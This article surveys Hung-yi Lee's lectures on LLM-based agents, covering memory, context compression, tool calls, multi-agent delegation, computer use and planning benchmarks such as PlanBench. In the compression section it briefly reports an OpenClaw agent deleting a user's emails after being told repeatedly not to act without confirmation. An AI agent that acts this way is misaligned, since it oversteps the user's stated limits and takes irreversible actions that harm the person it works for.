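# Hung-yi Lee's lectures on AI agents

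## The lectures and Lee's definition of an AI agent

Hung-yi Lee (李宏毅) is a professor of electrical engineering at National Taiwan University who works on speech and language processing. He teaches machine learning in Mandarin and puts his slides and recordings online. According to the university's *Principal Investigator* page, his YouTube channel has over 350,000 subscribers. His autumn 2025 course for beginners, *生成式人工智慧與機器學習導論* ("Introduction to Generative AI and Machine Learning"), had 2,080 places, about half of them for students at other universities.

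Lee has returned repeatedly to the subject of AI agents, systems that receive a goal from a person and work out the steps themselves, adjusting them as they go. The agents in his lectures run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT. He made a video about agents in April 2023, when AutoGPT, an open-source program that let a language model set and pursue its own sub-tasks, was briefly famous. He gave his first full lecture on them on 12 April 2024, *以大型語言模型打造的 AI Agent* ("AI Agents Built with Large Language Models"). A second followed on 7 March 2025 in National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning 2025 Spring* (2025), with slides titled *AI Agent*. On 19 September 2025, he discussed agents in terms of context engineering, which means choosing what text a model sees, in *一堂課搞懂 Context Engineering 的概念* ("Understanding Context Engineering in One Lecture"). He opened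 *Machine Learning 2026 Spring* (2026) with two more lectures, on 6 and 13 March. In the first, *解剖小龍蝦* ("Dissecting the Little Lobster"), he explained how OpenClaw works, an open-source program that connects a language model to a user's computer and messaging apps.

Qiang Sun of the University of Toronto made an English version of the March 2025 slides, *AI Agents*, with "Credits to Hung-yi Lee" on the title page. Sun added that the agents of 2023 were "Not working very well". Lee had written only that they went viral once that spring.

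### Continuing text

Lee bases his account of agents on a claim about what a language model does. He explains it most plainly in *一堂課搞懂生成式人工智慧的原理* ("Understanding the Principles of Generative AI in One Lecture"), from 12 September 2025. For example, a user asks which mountain is the highest in Taiwan. The model outputs one token (a word or piece of a word), in this case 玉, the first character of Yushan (玉山). Software appends that token to the question and feeds the longer text back into the model, which then outputs 山. On the third pass, the model outputs an end marker, and the software stops and shows the answer.

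At each pass the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. So the same question can produce "Yushan" one time and "It is Yushan" another. It will almost never produce "sandwich" (三明治), because 三 is so improbable after that question. Lee calls the whole process 接龍 (roughly, "text continuation"), after the game in which each player continues from where the last one stopped.

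The model works only from the text of the current call. Lee compares it to someone shut in a small dark room. If a user asks for today's date, the model can only make one up unless the input includes it. Developers supply the date in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that their software places before the user's request every time. The system prompt, the request and the earlier turns of the conversation make up the context, and the longest context a model accepts is its context window. Lee says the better models of March 2026 have context windows of a million tokens or more, but he warns that long inputs often make the continuation less accurate well before they reach the limit.

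A model can take earlier messages into account only because the software resends the whole conversation at every turn. In Lee's OpenClaw demonstration, the model received more than 4,000 tokens for one short question because the program had added the agent's name, aims, tools and much else before it.

### The 2024 diagram and the golem

In April 2024 Lee drew an agent as a set of boxes. A person supplies the ultimate goal, memory holds the agent's past experience, and the state describes its current surroundings. The model uses all three to write a plan, which Lee also labels a short-term goal. The plan leads to an action, which changes the environment outside the agent and results in a new state. The agent then reflects on what happened, which can change its memory and its next plan.

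Lee's worked example comes from the fantasy anime *Frieren*, in which examinees carry golems meant to get them out of a maze. He supposes that a language model controls one of these golems. Its ultimate goal is to act on its own and bring the examinee out safely, and its memory is empty. An image-captioning model describes in a sentence what the golem sees, which is an examinee lying in front of it, badly wounded by a magical replica. The language model continues this text with a plan to assess the injuries.

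Lee then raises the problem of how the golem carries out the plan, which he marks with three question marks. A step such as "Assess the injuries" is a sentence, and the golem has to turn it into body movements. Lee points to two papers on this problem and moves on.

While the golem is assessing the injuries, a replica attacks it, and the attack goes into its memory. Lee then returns the golem to the same wounded examinee, asks for a plan again, and compares it with the plan made when the memory was empty. The model and its goal are the same in both cases, but the plans differ because the model is continuing a different text the second time.

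Lee cites the ReAct, Reflexion and DEPS papers for the reflection step. He needs only their general idea that a model can put what has just happened into words and act differently as a result. The three mechanisms differ more than a single step in a diagram suggests.

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, let a model write thoughts between its actions. Formally, they enlarge the set of possible actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. A thought from L does not change the outside world, but it is added to the context, where it can guide the next action. With one or two worked examples in the prompt and no training, this method beat systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a household game played in text, and by 10 points on WebShop, a simulated online shop. However, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic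 Large Language Models* (2024) traces performance on tasks such as ALFWorld to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task, and finds that even swapping in synonyms disrupts it. This suggests that the interleaved thoughts were not responsible for the performance.

The golem's story follows Reflexion most closely. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent attempts a task and an evaluator scores the attempt. After a failure, a language model reads the record and the score and writes down what should have gone differently. The next attempt starts with that note in the context, along with at most a couple of earlier ones. A ReAct agent with these notes completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over repeated trials, whereas ReAct alone stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. The researchers reset the environment after each failure, and the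 golem in Lee's anime example likewise meets the same wounded examinee twice, but agents outside a game often can't retry the same situation.

*Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (DEPS; Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for repairing a plan midway and tests it in the video game Minecraft, where obtaining a diamond takes at least 13 sub-goals in the right order. When a sub-goal fails, one component describes the situation in words, and the language model explains the failure (for example, the agent had a wooden pickaxe but needed a stone one) and rewrites the plan. A selector then picks whichever available sub-goal the agent can reach soonest. Across 71 tasks, the method nearly doubled the success rate of earlier language-model planners. However, the selector and the controller that moves the character are also trained networks, which is one answer to Lee's three question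 marks.

Engineers still use these patterns. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), for example, describes a household agent that combines ReAct with Reflexion and keeps at most three lessons in memory.

### The loop of 2025, and where reinforcement learning went

By March 2025 Lee had simplified the diagram to a loop. A person gives the agent a goal. The agent receives an observation, takes an action, receives a new observation reflecting what the action changed, and repeats this cycle until it reaches the goal. Lee returns to memory and planning later in the lecture, listing them with tool use as abilities an agent needs.

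Lee's first example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The goal is to win, the observation is the position on the board, and the action is a move such as "5-5". Lee jokes on the slide that students may have heard this before, because lectures on reinforcement learning usually begin this way. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things and receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts its parameters so that it collects more reward. Lee objects that a model has to be trained this way for every task; a program trained to play Go, for example, can't book a restaurant.

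So Lee replaces the trained player with a language model. Software describes the goal and the board in words, the model writes that it will play at 5-5, and software translates the sentence back into a move. The model works on a single growing text that starts with the goal and then alternates between observations and actions. Lee says the model is "always doing text continuation", and an agent relies on abilities that the model already has. He devotes a slide to the point that no model is trained in this lecture, and in September he added that the lecture trains only humans.

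This describes the lecture correctly, but the abilities an agent draws on still came from training. Lee's own introduction to language models traces them to text from the internet, labelled examples and feedback from users. Training on such feedback is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers of agents also continued to train models further. A slide in the March 2025 lecture shows feedback updating the model's parameters, but Lee marks this option "Not Today". *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) belongs to a line of work that took this option, and cites systems such as RAGEN and DeepResearcher, whose developers trained language-model agents by reinforcement learning over many steps. Lee's contrast is best understood as one between training a player from scratch for each game and starting from a model that can already read the rules.

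### Two advantages, tested

Lee claims two benefits for agents built on language models. One is that they have almost unlimited possible actions, especially once they have tools, because a language model can write anything. AlphaGo, by comparison, chooses among at most 361 positions on a 19 × 19 board.

However, a model can write more than it can do. Yao and colleagues let their agent think in unrestricted language, but in their Wikipedia experiments only three of its actions had any effect: searching for a page, looking up a string on it, and finishing with an answer. An agent's effective range is whatever the connected software will execute. That range can be very wide. OpenClaw includes a tool that runs any text command on the user's computer, so Lee's "almost unlimited" is close to literal there, for harm as well as for good. Yao and colleagues also note that learning in such a large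 space is hard unless the model already has a strong grasp of language. AlphaGo's narrow choice of moves did not handicap it at Go. A language model's wider range has the real advantage of making it more general, but does not necessarily make it better at a particular task.

The other claimed benefit is more informative feedback. In Lee's example, an AI programmer writes code that fails to compile. Under reinforcement learning, it receives a reward of −1 with no explanation. A language model can read the compiler's error message, which may name the faulty line.

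The evidence here is better. Wang and colleagues observe that telling a model only whether a sub-goal succeeded is often not enough for it to fix its plan. Shinn and colleagues compared two ways of helping an agent retry questions it had got wrong. Showing the agent its last attempt along with a written reflection raised accuracy by 8 percentage points more than showing it the attempt alone. But the environment in that experiment reported only success or failure, and the model wrote the reflection itself. Written feedback can therefore help even when the environment provides only a score. It can also be wrong, and Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the model's ability to judge its own work and is not guaranteed to succeed.

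Lee's comparison is also a little unfair to reinforcement learning. A program trained that way could also receive the error message as an observation; the −1 is there to change the parameters. That change lasts, while what an agent learns from an error message helps only as long as it remains in the context or in some store that the agent consults. This is why memory takes up so much of the later lectures.

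### What counts as an agent

Lee opens the March 2025 lecture by saying that the term "AI agent" is widely used and that his meaning may differ from what students find elsewhere. He contrasts agents with the ordinary way of using AI, in which a person gives one command and gets one action. His example of a task for an agent is a research problem, which requires forming a hypothesis, running experiments, analyzing the results and adjusting the plan in response.

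In September 2025 he added a third category between the two, the agentic workflow. His example is grading homework, which his own courses do partly with AI. A model checks whether the answer is relevant, then gives a score, then checks the score. People fixed the order of these model calls in advance as a standard operating procedure, whereas in an agent the model chooses the steps.

The distinction is useful but less clear in practice than on the slide. Lee also describes OpenClaw's "skills", text files that tell an agent how to do a job such as making a video, as standard operating procedures. The agent decides when to open the file, but then it follows a workflow that somebody, possibly the model itself, wrote earlier. By May 2026, in *人工智慧能否自我成長 (下集)* ("Can AI Improve Itself, Part 2"), Lee was using a different kind of formula, "AI Agent = Harness + LLM", where the harness is the ordinary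 software around the model. This defines an agent by its parts and would include many systems whose steps are fixed.

In Go, the agent's loop is turn-based. It observes, acts, and waits. Lee argues that more realistic settings are continuous, so a new observation can arrive in the middle of an action and the agent has to change course at once. In his example of a spoken conversation, a user asks for a story, and the agent begins one about a small village. When the user murmurs "ok", the agent should keep talking. When the user then says to stop because the story is no good, the agent has to break off and apologise.

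## Memory, limited context and dividing work among agents

The longer an agent runs, the harder its history is to handle. Every observation and action lengthens the text that the model continues, and in March 2025 Lee asked what should happen at observation 10,000. If the software resends everything, the model has to process the agent's entire history before each new action. Lee likens this to hyperthymesia, a rare condition in which people recall almost every day they have lived.

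Lee's solution is to store the history outside the context and give the model only what is relevant to the current step. He divides this work among three modules: write, read and reflection.

### Write, read and reflection

The write module decides whether a new event is worth keeping. Without it, Lee warns, the memory would fill with trivia. The read module uses the current observation as a search query and adds the relevant experiences to the context. Lee points out that this is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and gives the model the results. Here the documents record the agent's own experience. The reflection module reorganises stored memories, for example by forming a general thought from several events or linking them in a knowledge graph, a network of things and the relations between them.

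Lee's main example is *Generative Agents* (Park and colleagues, 2023), which used ChatGPT to run 25 characters in a small video-game town. Its write step is much less selective than the one Lee describes, because it stores everything a character perceives in a "memory stream", even an unoccupied desk in the library. As the program stores each memory, it prompts the language model to rate the memory's poignancy from 1 to 10. Cleaning a room scored 2, and asking a crush out on a date scored 8.

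The selection happens at reading time, when the program gives every memory a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Importance is the rating from 1 to 10. The program multiplies recency by 0.995 for every game hour since it last retrieved the memory, so a memory left alone for a day keeps about 89% of its recency score. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The program turns both texts into lists of numbers (embeddings) and computes the cosine of the angle between them. It rescales all three scores to between 0 and 1, adds them, and puts as many of the top-scoring memories into the prompt as will fit.

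Storing everything preserves observations that a strict write module may discard permanently, even though they matter later. For example, an observation that the refrigerator is empty seems trivial until someone wants to cook. But the store grows quickly, and retrieving the right memories then depends on how well they are ranked.

The program starts a reflection when the importance ratings of recent events total more than 150, which happened two or three times per game day. It shows the model the 100 latest records and asks for three high-level questions that those records could answer. It then retrieves memories for each question, asks the model for insights and the records that support them, and stores the insights as new memories. In one example, a user asked a student named Klaus which acquaintance he would choose to spend an hour with. With raw observations alone, the agent picked Wolfgang,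 a dorm neighbour whom Klaus often passed but hardly knew. With reflections, it picked Maria, who shares his interest in research.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a course text, still teaches this design. But Park and colleagues wanted believable characters, and an agent doing someone's work needs more than that. *Memory Harnesses for Long-Running Research Agents* (Druga, 2026) describes an experiment with a research agent in which the ranking of memories mattered more than simply enabling recall. The agent could retrieve correct evidence and still give a wrong answer.

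### StreamBench and the use of failures

Lee's evidence that memory improves performance comes from *StreamBench* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark he co-wrote. It gave models a long series of questions one at a time. After each answer, the model learned only whether it was right (1) or wrong (0). The score was the average over the series, so an agent that learned early gained more. The model's parameters stayed fixed, and only the prompt and the memory changed.

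The researchers compared several ways of using past answers. MemPrompt stores every question and answer, marked as correct or incorrect, and retrieves the entries closest to the new question. Self-StreamICL works similarly but stores only correct answers. In MAM-StreamICL, three different models take turns answering and share one memory of correct answers. The baselines included a model given no examples (zero-shot) and one given a few correct examples prepared in advance (few-shot). The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku in every column except the last.

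| Task (dataset) | Zero-shot | Few-shot | MemPrompt | Self-StreamICL | MAM-StreamICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries (Spider) | 67.9 | 68.6 | 70.8 | 74.6 | 75.7 |
| Database queries (CoSQL) | 50.6 | 50.6 | 53.3 | 55.1 | 55.2 |
| Database queries (BIRD) | 29.6 | 30.4 | 32.0 | 35.3 | 36.4 |
| Python programming (DS-1000) | 37.7 | 33.3 | 35.5 | 41.3 | 43.1 |
| Tool use (ToolBench) | 61.4 | 68.6 | 64.3 | 71.3 | 75.9 |
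| Medical diagnosis (DDXPlus) | 52.9 | 61.0 | 54.0 | 70.6 | 83.5 |
| Question answering (HotpotQA) | 48.5 | 53.1 | 52.6 | 54.8 | 55.2 |

Leaving the failures out of memory made a large difference, especially in medical diagnosis. Wu and colleagues tested this by running MemPrompt and the simpler GrowPrompt, which shows only the most recent answers, with different selections of past entries. Using only correct answers consistently beat zero-shot, while using only wrong ones lowered accuracy, sometimes below zero-shot, even though the prompt labeled them as wrong. Lee wrote on his slide, "Negative feedback is unhelpful." In September 2025, he compared such feedback to telling someone not to think of a white bear.

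The StreamBench experiment supports a rule against filling a memory with unexplained wrong answers, which is narrower than the rule on the slide. Each stored failure in the experiment consisted of a question, a wrong answer and the information that it was wrong. In a diagnosis task with 49 possible answers, ruling out one still leaves 48. The notes in Reflexion, by contrast, suggested what the agent should have done differently, and they helped. An agent in the middle of a task also needs a record of which command just failed, or it may repeat it. The online handbook *Context Engineering* lists keeping errors in the context among the principles that the developers of Manus, a commercial agent, drew from building it.

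The size of the gain also depends on how much one question helps with the next. GPT-4o, a stronger model, rose from 70.6% to 92.0% on medical diagnosis with Self-StreamICL, but only from 65.5% to 67.0% on HotpotQA, where ordinary few-shot examples did almost as well. Patients with similar symptoms often have the same disease, whereas the answer to one trivia question seldom helps with another. The ranking of methods stayed mostly the same when the researchers shuffled the questions into five orders. But the feedback came from known correct answers, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback can be noisier. The questions were also separate exercises of one kind, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can remember a promise it made 3,000 steps earlier.

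Lee gives a more practical example in *Harness Engineering*, a later 2026 National Taiwan University lecture. A user asks an agent for a teaching video, rejects the white background, then complains that the text is too small. These complaints are useful because they identify what to change. Once the result is right, the user tells the agent to record the successful experience as a skill file.

### Reading a million tokens

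Lee argues that a larger context window does not make all this unnecessary, because a model that can read a million tokens may not understand them. He also argues against having a RAG system retrieve as much as possible, citing a graph from the data company Databricks in which retrieving more material improves the results at first and then makes them worse.

He cites *Lost in the Middle* (2023), in which Liu and colleagues moved the document containing an answer to different places among distracting documents. Accuracy was worst when the answer was in the middle and better when it was near the beginning or end, according to the summary in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024). *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens and found only part of this pattern. Models generally favoured the most recent text, but on long inputs they often did better with a fact in the middle than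 with one at the start.

Lee's newer source, *Context Rot* (July 2025), reports tests of 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Hong, Troynikov and Huber hid a sentence in a long text and asked a question that it answered, using eight input lengths and 11 positions. The sentence and the question stayed the same while the surrounding text grew, so a harder question could not explain a fall in accuracy. They found no effect of position, but accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence were less similar in meaning.

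Hong and colleagues then added distractors, sentences on the same subject that didn't answer the question. For example, when the question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, a distractor gave the best writing advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, especially in longer texts. An agent's history contains many similar distractors, such as an earlier version of a file or a restaurant that turned out to be full. The researchers work for Chroma, which sells retrieval software and so benefits from doubts about long contexts, but they published the code to repeat the tests.

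Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the exact curves are out of date, but long histories were still a problem for agents in 2026. *A Survey of Token Compression in the AI Agent Lifecycle*, a preprint from July 2026, calls the rapid growth of tokens a defining bottleneck in long tasks. Its claim is mainly about length and cost, and does not establish how much accuracy the best current models lose at a million tokens. Lee's warning is better supported for 2025 models than for those of late 2026.

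### Selecting and compressing

In September 2025, Lee gave three methods of context engineering: select, compress, and use several agents.

Selection covers the read module and ordinary document search. A language model can choose the search terms, then a smaller model can re-rank the results or pick out individual sentences. By March 2026 Lee was also applying selection to file reading. An agent can request a log and give a purpose, such as "bug fixing". A small model trained for the job then removes the unrelated parts, so the agent doesn't have to load the whole log.

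OpenClaw uses selection for its own memory, which Lee describes as a set of text files. A new file each day records what happened, and MEMORY.md holds long-term facts, such as the agent's birthday. The language model decides when and what to write, and nothing is saved unless it calls the writing tool. When a user asks about past work, the agent searches the files in small chunks and loads only the lines it needs. *openclaw and future of agents* (2026) gives the ranking formula as 0.7 × similarity in meaning + 0.3 × keyword match. Unlike the village's formula, it has no terms for recency or importance, although the dated file names preserve the order of events.

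Compression shortens material already in the context. In Lee's September example, an agent books a restaurant by operating a website, which fills the context with mouse positions, clicks and the steps for closing a pop-up advertisement. After the booking, a single line can replace these details: restaurant A, 19 September, 6 p.m., ten people.

Over a long run, the software has to compress the agent's history repeatedly. After 100 steps, the model writes a summary. After the next 100, it summarises those steps together with the first summary, and so on. Lee says distant memories gradually fade. The losses add up even when each summary is good. If a detail had a 90% chance of surviving each round, it would have only about a 35% chance of surviving ten.

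Compressing an agent's context can remove short but important details. Fudan University describes a Meta employee who repeatedly told an OpenClaw agent not to act without confirmation, then watched it delete emails from a real inbox. A later analysis suggested that context compression may have contributed. This could happen if a summary kept the task but dropped the user's restriction.

Lee's March 2026 lecture covers attempts to make better summaries. A method called ACON uses a language model's feedback on summaries to improve the instructions for writing later ones. One such instruction is to preserve login details and the safeguards on protected functions. Another option is to replace an old tool output with a short note that an output was once there, instead of summarizing it. This deletes the whole output but keeps the user's instructions and the agent's actions word for word. If the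 note also names a file containing the output, the agent can read the output again.

The claim in *openclaw and future of agents* that compression allows endless conversations without losing information also depends on keeping the original on disk. Nothing is lost from the disk, but the model will search for missing information only if it detects that something is missing from its context, and a summary gives no sign of what it left out. Tests can overlook such omissions too. *LLMs Take Out the Agent’s Trash* describes Self-GC, a method from researchers at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu in which a language model manages an agent's context. Their evaluation measured whether important details survived, but not whether the agent's final output was still good.

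### Letting the model edit its own context

People can set a rule for when to compress, such as a maximum length, or leave the decision to the model. Lee writes that language models don't like compressing, which amounts to erasing their own memory. A system called AgentFold lets the model fold chosen steps into one line, for example replacing two steps of web searching with the finding that Yushan is Taiwan's highest mountain. Lee notes that this works only after further training. Another method, SUPO, uses reinforcement learning to train the model to write summaries that help it finish the task. Both methods require training, which his 2025 lectures on agents left out.

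Other systems let an unchanged model maintain a document for its own later use. In Dynamic Cheatsheet, the model saves strategies, reusable code and important findings after each task. Agentic Context Engineering divides this work among a generator that attempts the task, a reflector that examines the attempt, and a curator that edits a "playbook". Each edit changes only one passage, which avoids some of the gradual loss that comes from summarising a summary. Recursive Language Models keep most of the context on disk and show the model only a description of it. The model then writes small programs to search the rest.

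Lee ends this part by asking whether to leave everything to the language model, and he leaves the question open. A poor entry in a playbook affects every later task that uses it, much as stored wrong answers did in StreamBench. The best arrangement also differs between models. In the *Harness Engineering* lecture, Lee describes a Claude Sonnet model with "context anxiety", which works better when the software restarts it from a summary. A Claude Opus model, by contrast, can carry on in one continuous context.

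### Why use several agents?

Lee's third method is to give parts of a task to other agents. His September 2025 example is organising a trip. A single agent plans the trip, books a table on the restaurant's website, then moves on to the hotel's website. By then, its context contains every click from the restaurant booking.

With several agents, a lead agent makes the plan and tells Agent 1 to book the restaurant. Agent 1 deals with the website in a context that contains only this job, then reports that it has made the booking. The lead agent then sends Agent 2 to book the hotel in the same way. The lead agent's context ends up with the plan, two instructions and two short reports. All three agents could run on the same language model, because the benefit comes from separating their contexts.

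The arrangement works well when the parts are nearly independent, but sometimes one booking affects another. If the only free table is at 9 p.m. on the far side of town, the lead agent should change the hotel booking, which it can do only if Agent 1 reports the table's time and place rather than just "booked". The lead agent has to tell Agent 1 in advance which details to report, or ask for them afterwards.

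In March 2026, Lee described sub-agents as a form of compression that the model carries out itself. Calling a sub-agent has the same effect on the main context as doing the work there and deleting everything except the result. In his OpenClaw example, the main agent has to compare two research papers. It starts two sub-agents, which each read one paper and return a summary. Each sub-agent has a shortened system prompt to keep it on task. The main agent compares the summaries without loading the full papers, so it can't notice a difference that both summaries omit. Since agents start sub-agents with a tool, a sub-agent could also use that tool to start its own, and Lee asks who would do the work if every agent outsourced it. The software prevents this by disabling that tool for sub-agents.

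Agents may also need training to delegate well. Lee describes a reinforcement learning method in which rewarding correct final answers was not enough, so the developers also penalised the main agent for letting its context grow too long and penalised work outside the assigned sub-task.

*Context Engineering* reports that Anthropic's multi-agent research system, in which a lead agent directs others, improved on a single agent by 90.2%. This shows that delegation can help in research, where agents can follow separate lines of inquiry. The figure alone doesn't separate the effect of cleaner contexts from the effect of running more agents.

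People also use several agents to divide work by role. Lee introduces his multi-agent method with ChatDev, an open-source project in which language models play the staff of a software company, such as programmers and testers. The roles give each agent a different job and a reason to check the others' work. The agents in the trip example don't need different roles, and would benefit from separate contexts even if they had identical instructions. ChatDev could also assign its roles within one shared conversation, but this would do little to shorten each agent's context.

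StreamBench gives another reason, which is that different models make different mistakes. GPT-3.5 Turbo was good at recognising acute rhinosinusitis but poor at recognising the chronic form, which Claude 3 Haiku could recognise. When three models shared their correct answers, accuracy on medical diagnosis reached 83.5%, compared with an average of 70.6% when each learned only from itself. Only one model answered each question, so the cost stayed at that of an average single agent. These models gained from sharing experience, whereas the trip agents gain from keeping their working details separate. A system can do both by isolating work in progress and sharing what proved correct.

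### Collaboration and Moltbook

In his March 2026 lecture, Lee asks which ways for agents to work together are most effective. In one arrangement he draws, agents propose plans A and B, others suggest improvements, and an agent combines the results into plan C. He also shows agents playing deception games such as Werewolf, in which some players have to hide their identity from the rest.

He then turns to Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to each other. Agents there created a "Crustacean" religion with five tenets, including that memory is sacred and that context is consciousness. Memory and context are also common themes in the agents' prompts, which are full of instructions about memory files and context. According to research Lee presents next, the agents typically reply once and almost never have a deep exchange, and those that talk most about self-awareness and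 identity interact with the fewest others. In the trip example, the lead agent uses each report to decide what to do next, but most Moltbook posts don't guide another agent's work in this way.

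## Using tools, operating a computer and planning

A language model produces only text, so an agent can book a table or delete a file only if other software acts on what the model writes. Lee explains how this works with an example from March 2025, in which a user asks GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for the temperature in Kaohsiung at 2 p.m. on 10 March 2025.

### How a tool call works

The first part of the system prompt in this example explains how to use tools in general. When a question goes beyond what the model knows, the model should write a command between two markers, and the result will come back between two other markers. The only tool available is a function called Temperature, which takes a place and a time. The second part of the prompt describes this function and gives a sample call for Taipei.

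The model continues this text by writing `Temperature('Kaohsiung', '2025.03.10 14:00')` between the markers. Lee notes on the slide that this is just a string of text and can't call the function itself. A program set up by the agent's developer finds the command, runs the function and adds the result, 32 degrees Celsius, to the context. The model then continues the text with a sentence giving the temperature as 32 degrees, which is the only part the user sees.

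The model decides that it needs the tool and fills in the place and time. It doesn't run the tool, and it can't observe whether the tool ran. If someone typed "32 degrees" between the markers by hand, the model would receive the same text, which is one reason wrong tool outputs are a problem.

Lee says there are many ways to connect tools and presents this as a general-purpose one. Using a tool doesn't require knowing how it works inside, so the tool can also be another AI model. In one of his examples, a text-only model must answer questions about a recording. It queries a speech model for the speaker's words and mood, then works from the written replies.

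### Choosing, making and skipping tools

An agent may have hundreds of tools, and their descriptions alone could fill much of the context. As with memories, Lee's solution is to store the descriptions elsewhere and retrieve only those relevant to the current step. He called this "Tool RAG" in September 2025. Like other retrieval, it can miss relevant items, and the model won't call a tool whose description wasn't retrieved.

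Models can also write their own tools and add them to the store. Lee gives an example from OpenClaw in his March 2026 lecture at National Taiwan University. His agent, 小金 (Xiao Jin), makes videos with a speech synthesis tool that garbled the sentence "I am Xiao Jin". The agent is then told to check each recording with speech recognition and try again if the words come out very different, up to five times. It writes a script that runs the whole loop and saves the first recording whose transcript is similar enough to the intended text. One call to the script replaces up to ten separate tool calls, each of which would have gone back to the language model. However, in the outline on Lee's slide, the script saves nothing if all five attempts fail, so someone still has to test what the agent writes.

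Lee also warns that using a tool is not always efficient. In his example, a person can work out 3 × 4 faster than they can find a calculator, and a model can write 12 directly. To use a calculator, the model would have to write the command, wait for the software and then process the context again.

### Operating a computer

An agent that operates a computer follows the same loop. The model receives a task and a screenshot and writes a mouse or keyboard action. Software performs the action and returns a new screenshot. Lee's example tasks are ordering a pizza and shopping online. In September 2025 he wrote that language models can do whatever people can do with a computer. That fairly describes the controls they have, but in early tests they performed far worse than people.

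Lee traces the idea back to *World of Bits* (2017), a platform for training agents on web tasks. Its tasks, known as MiniWoB, were among the first interactive simulations of this kind. But according to *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024), they were so simplified that success on them did not carry over directly to real websites. Lee then shows WebArena, which has 812 tasks on working copies of five kinds of site, including a shop, a discussion forum and a map service. VisualWebArena adds 910 tasks that require understanding images. Because the sites are copies, researchers can reset them after every attempt. People completed 78% of the WebArena tasks and 89% of the VisualWebArena tasks, while agents in 2024 typically completed less than 20%.

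By March 2025 Lee could also point to commercial products that work on real websites, Anthropic's Computer Use and OpenAI's Operator. A year later his main example was OpenClaw, which controls a computer mostly through shell commands, the typed instructions that programmers use. Lee's explanation is that language models are good at writing text commands. With commands, the model also doesn't have to find the right button in a picture of the screen, although many websites can only be used that way.

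Lee demonstrates the loop with two text files. A user tells the agent to read a question from one and write the answer in the other. The model writes a Read command, and OpenClaw runs it on the computer and returns the file's contents as text. The model then writes a Write command containing the answer, which OpenClaw runs before returning "done". Finally, the model writes a message telling the user that the task is complete, and OpenClaw sends it through WhatsApp.

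### Plans have to change

In the simplest version of the loop, an agent reacts to each observation as it arrives. Lee contrasts this with planning, in which the model first writes a series of actions, keeps that plan in its context and follows it. He adds that this is never that easy, because an opponent in a board game may make an unexpected move, or a pop-up advertisement on a website may cover the button the agent was about to click. The remaining steps then no longer fit the situation, so the model has to write a new plan from its current position. Lee's 2024 diagram already included this return from the environment to the plan.

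He then asks whether language models can plan at all. They readily produce sensible-looking plans for everyday activities, but *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) points out that people judge such plans generously. The paper divides planning into knowing which actions exist and ordering them so that no step undoes or blocks another. Text from the internet helps a great deal with the first part, and a wedding plan can look good on that basis alone because nobody runs it through a checker.

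### Blocks with invented verbs

The first test in Lee's second part is a set of puzzles about stacking coloured blocks. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) provides 600 of them, with three to five blocks each. In Lee's example, a blue block is on top of an orange one, and the goal is to reverse them. The solution takes four steps: lift off the blue block, put it on the table, pick up the orange block, and stack it on the blue one. The prompt states the rules, and software checks whether the plan obeys them and reaches the goal.

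Stacking blocks is a classic exercise in AI, so Lee asks whether the model might have seen similar questions before. The researchers therefore disguised the puzzles. "Pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", and the condition that the hand is empty became "harmony". In this version, a goal may be to make object c crave object a. The rules have the same structure, so a conventional planning program treats both versions as the same problem. A second disguise replaced the names with random strings. The table gives the number of puzzles solved out of 600 when the prompt contained no worked example.

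| Version | GPT-4 (2023) | o1-preview (2024) | Fast Downward, a conventional planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 210 | 587 | 600 |
| Misleading names | 1 | 317 | 600 |
| Random names | 0 | 224 | 600 |

GPT-4's sharp drop in score suggests that it was relying on familiar words. Lee next shows *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), the source of the o1-preview results. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, and it solved hundreds of disguised puzzles when no earlier model had reached 5%. Its score still fell by almost half when the puzzles were disguised. Even with ordinary names, it solved only 24% of 110 larger puzzles that needed at least 20 steps. When the researchers made 100 puzzles impossible, it recognised 27 of them and produced a full but useless plan for 54.

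The study tested people only on the ordinary version of the puzzles, where 39 of 50 people, each given one puzzle, found a valid plan. People might also find it hard to keep track of which objects they had attacked or feasted on, so the study doesn't show how much of the drop is specific to language models.

PlanBench also tests Lee's point about revising plans. Partway through a plan, the block in the hand unexpectedly ends up on top of another block, and the model has to continue from there. Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-4 succeeded in 48% of these cases, compared with 34% when it planned from the start with one worked example. Replanning was therefore no harder than planning from the start in this test, perhaps because part of the work was already done. But the prompt told the model what had changed, whereas an agent on a website has to notice a pop-up on its own.

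### Planning a trip

Lee's second test, *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), is closer to an agent's ordinary work. It contains 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. The agent has six tools for searching almost four million records of flights, restaurants, accommodation and so on. Its plan must keep to the traveller's budget and any other stated wishes, such as a type of cuisine or no flights, and follow common-sense rules, such as not visiting the same attraction twice. A plan passes only if it meets every requirement, and each request has at least one known solution.

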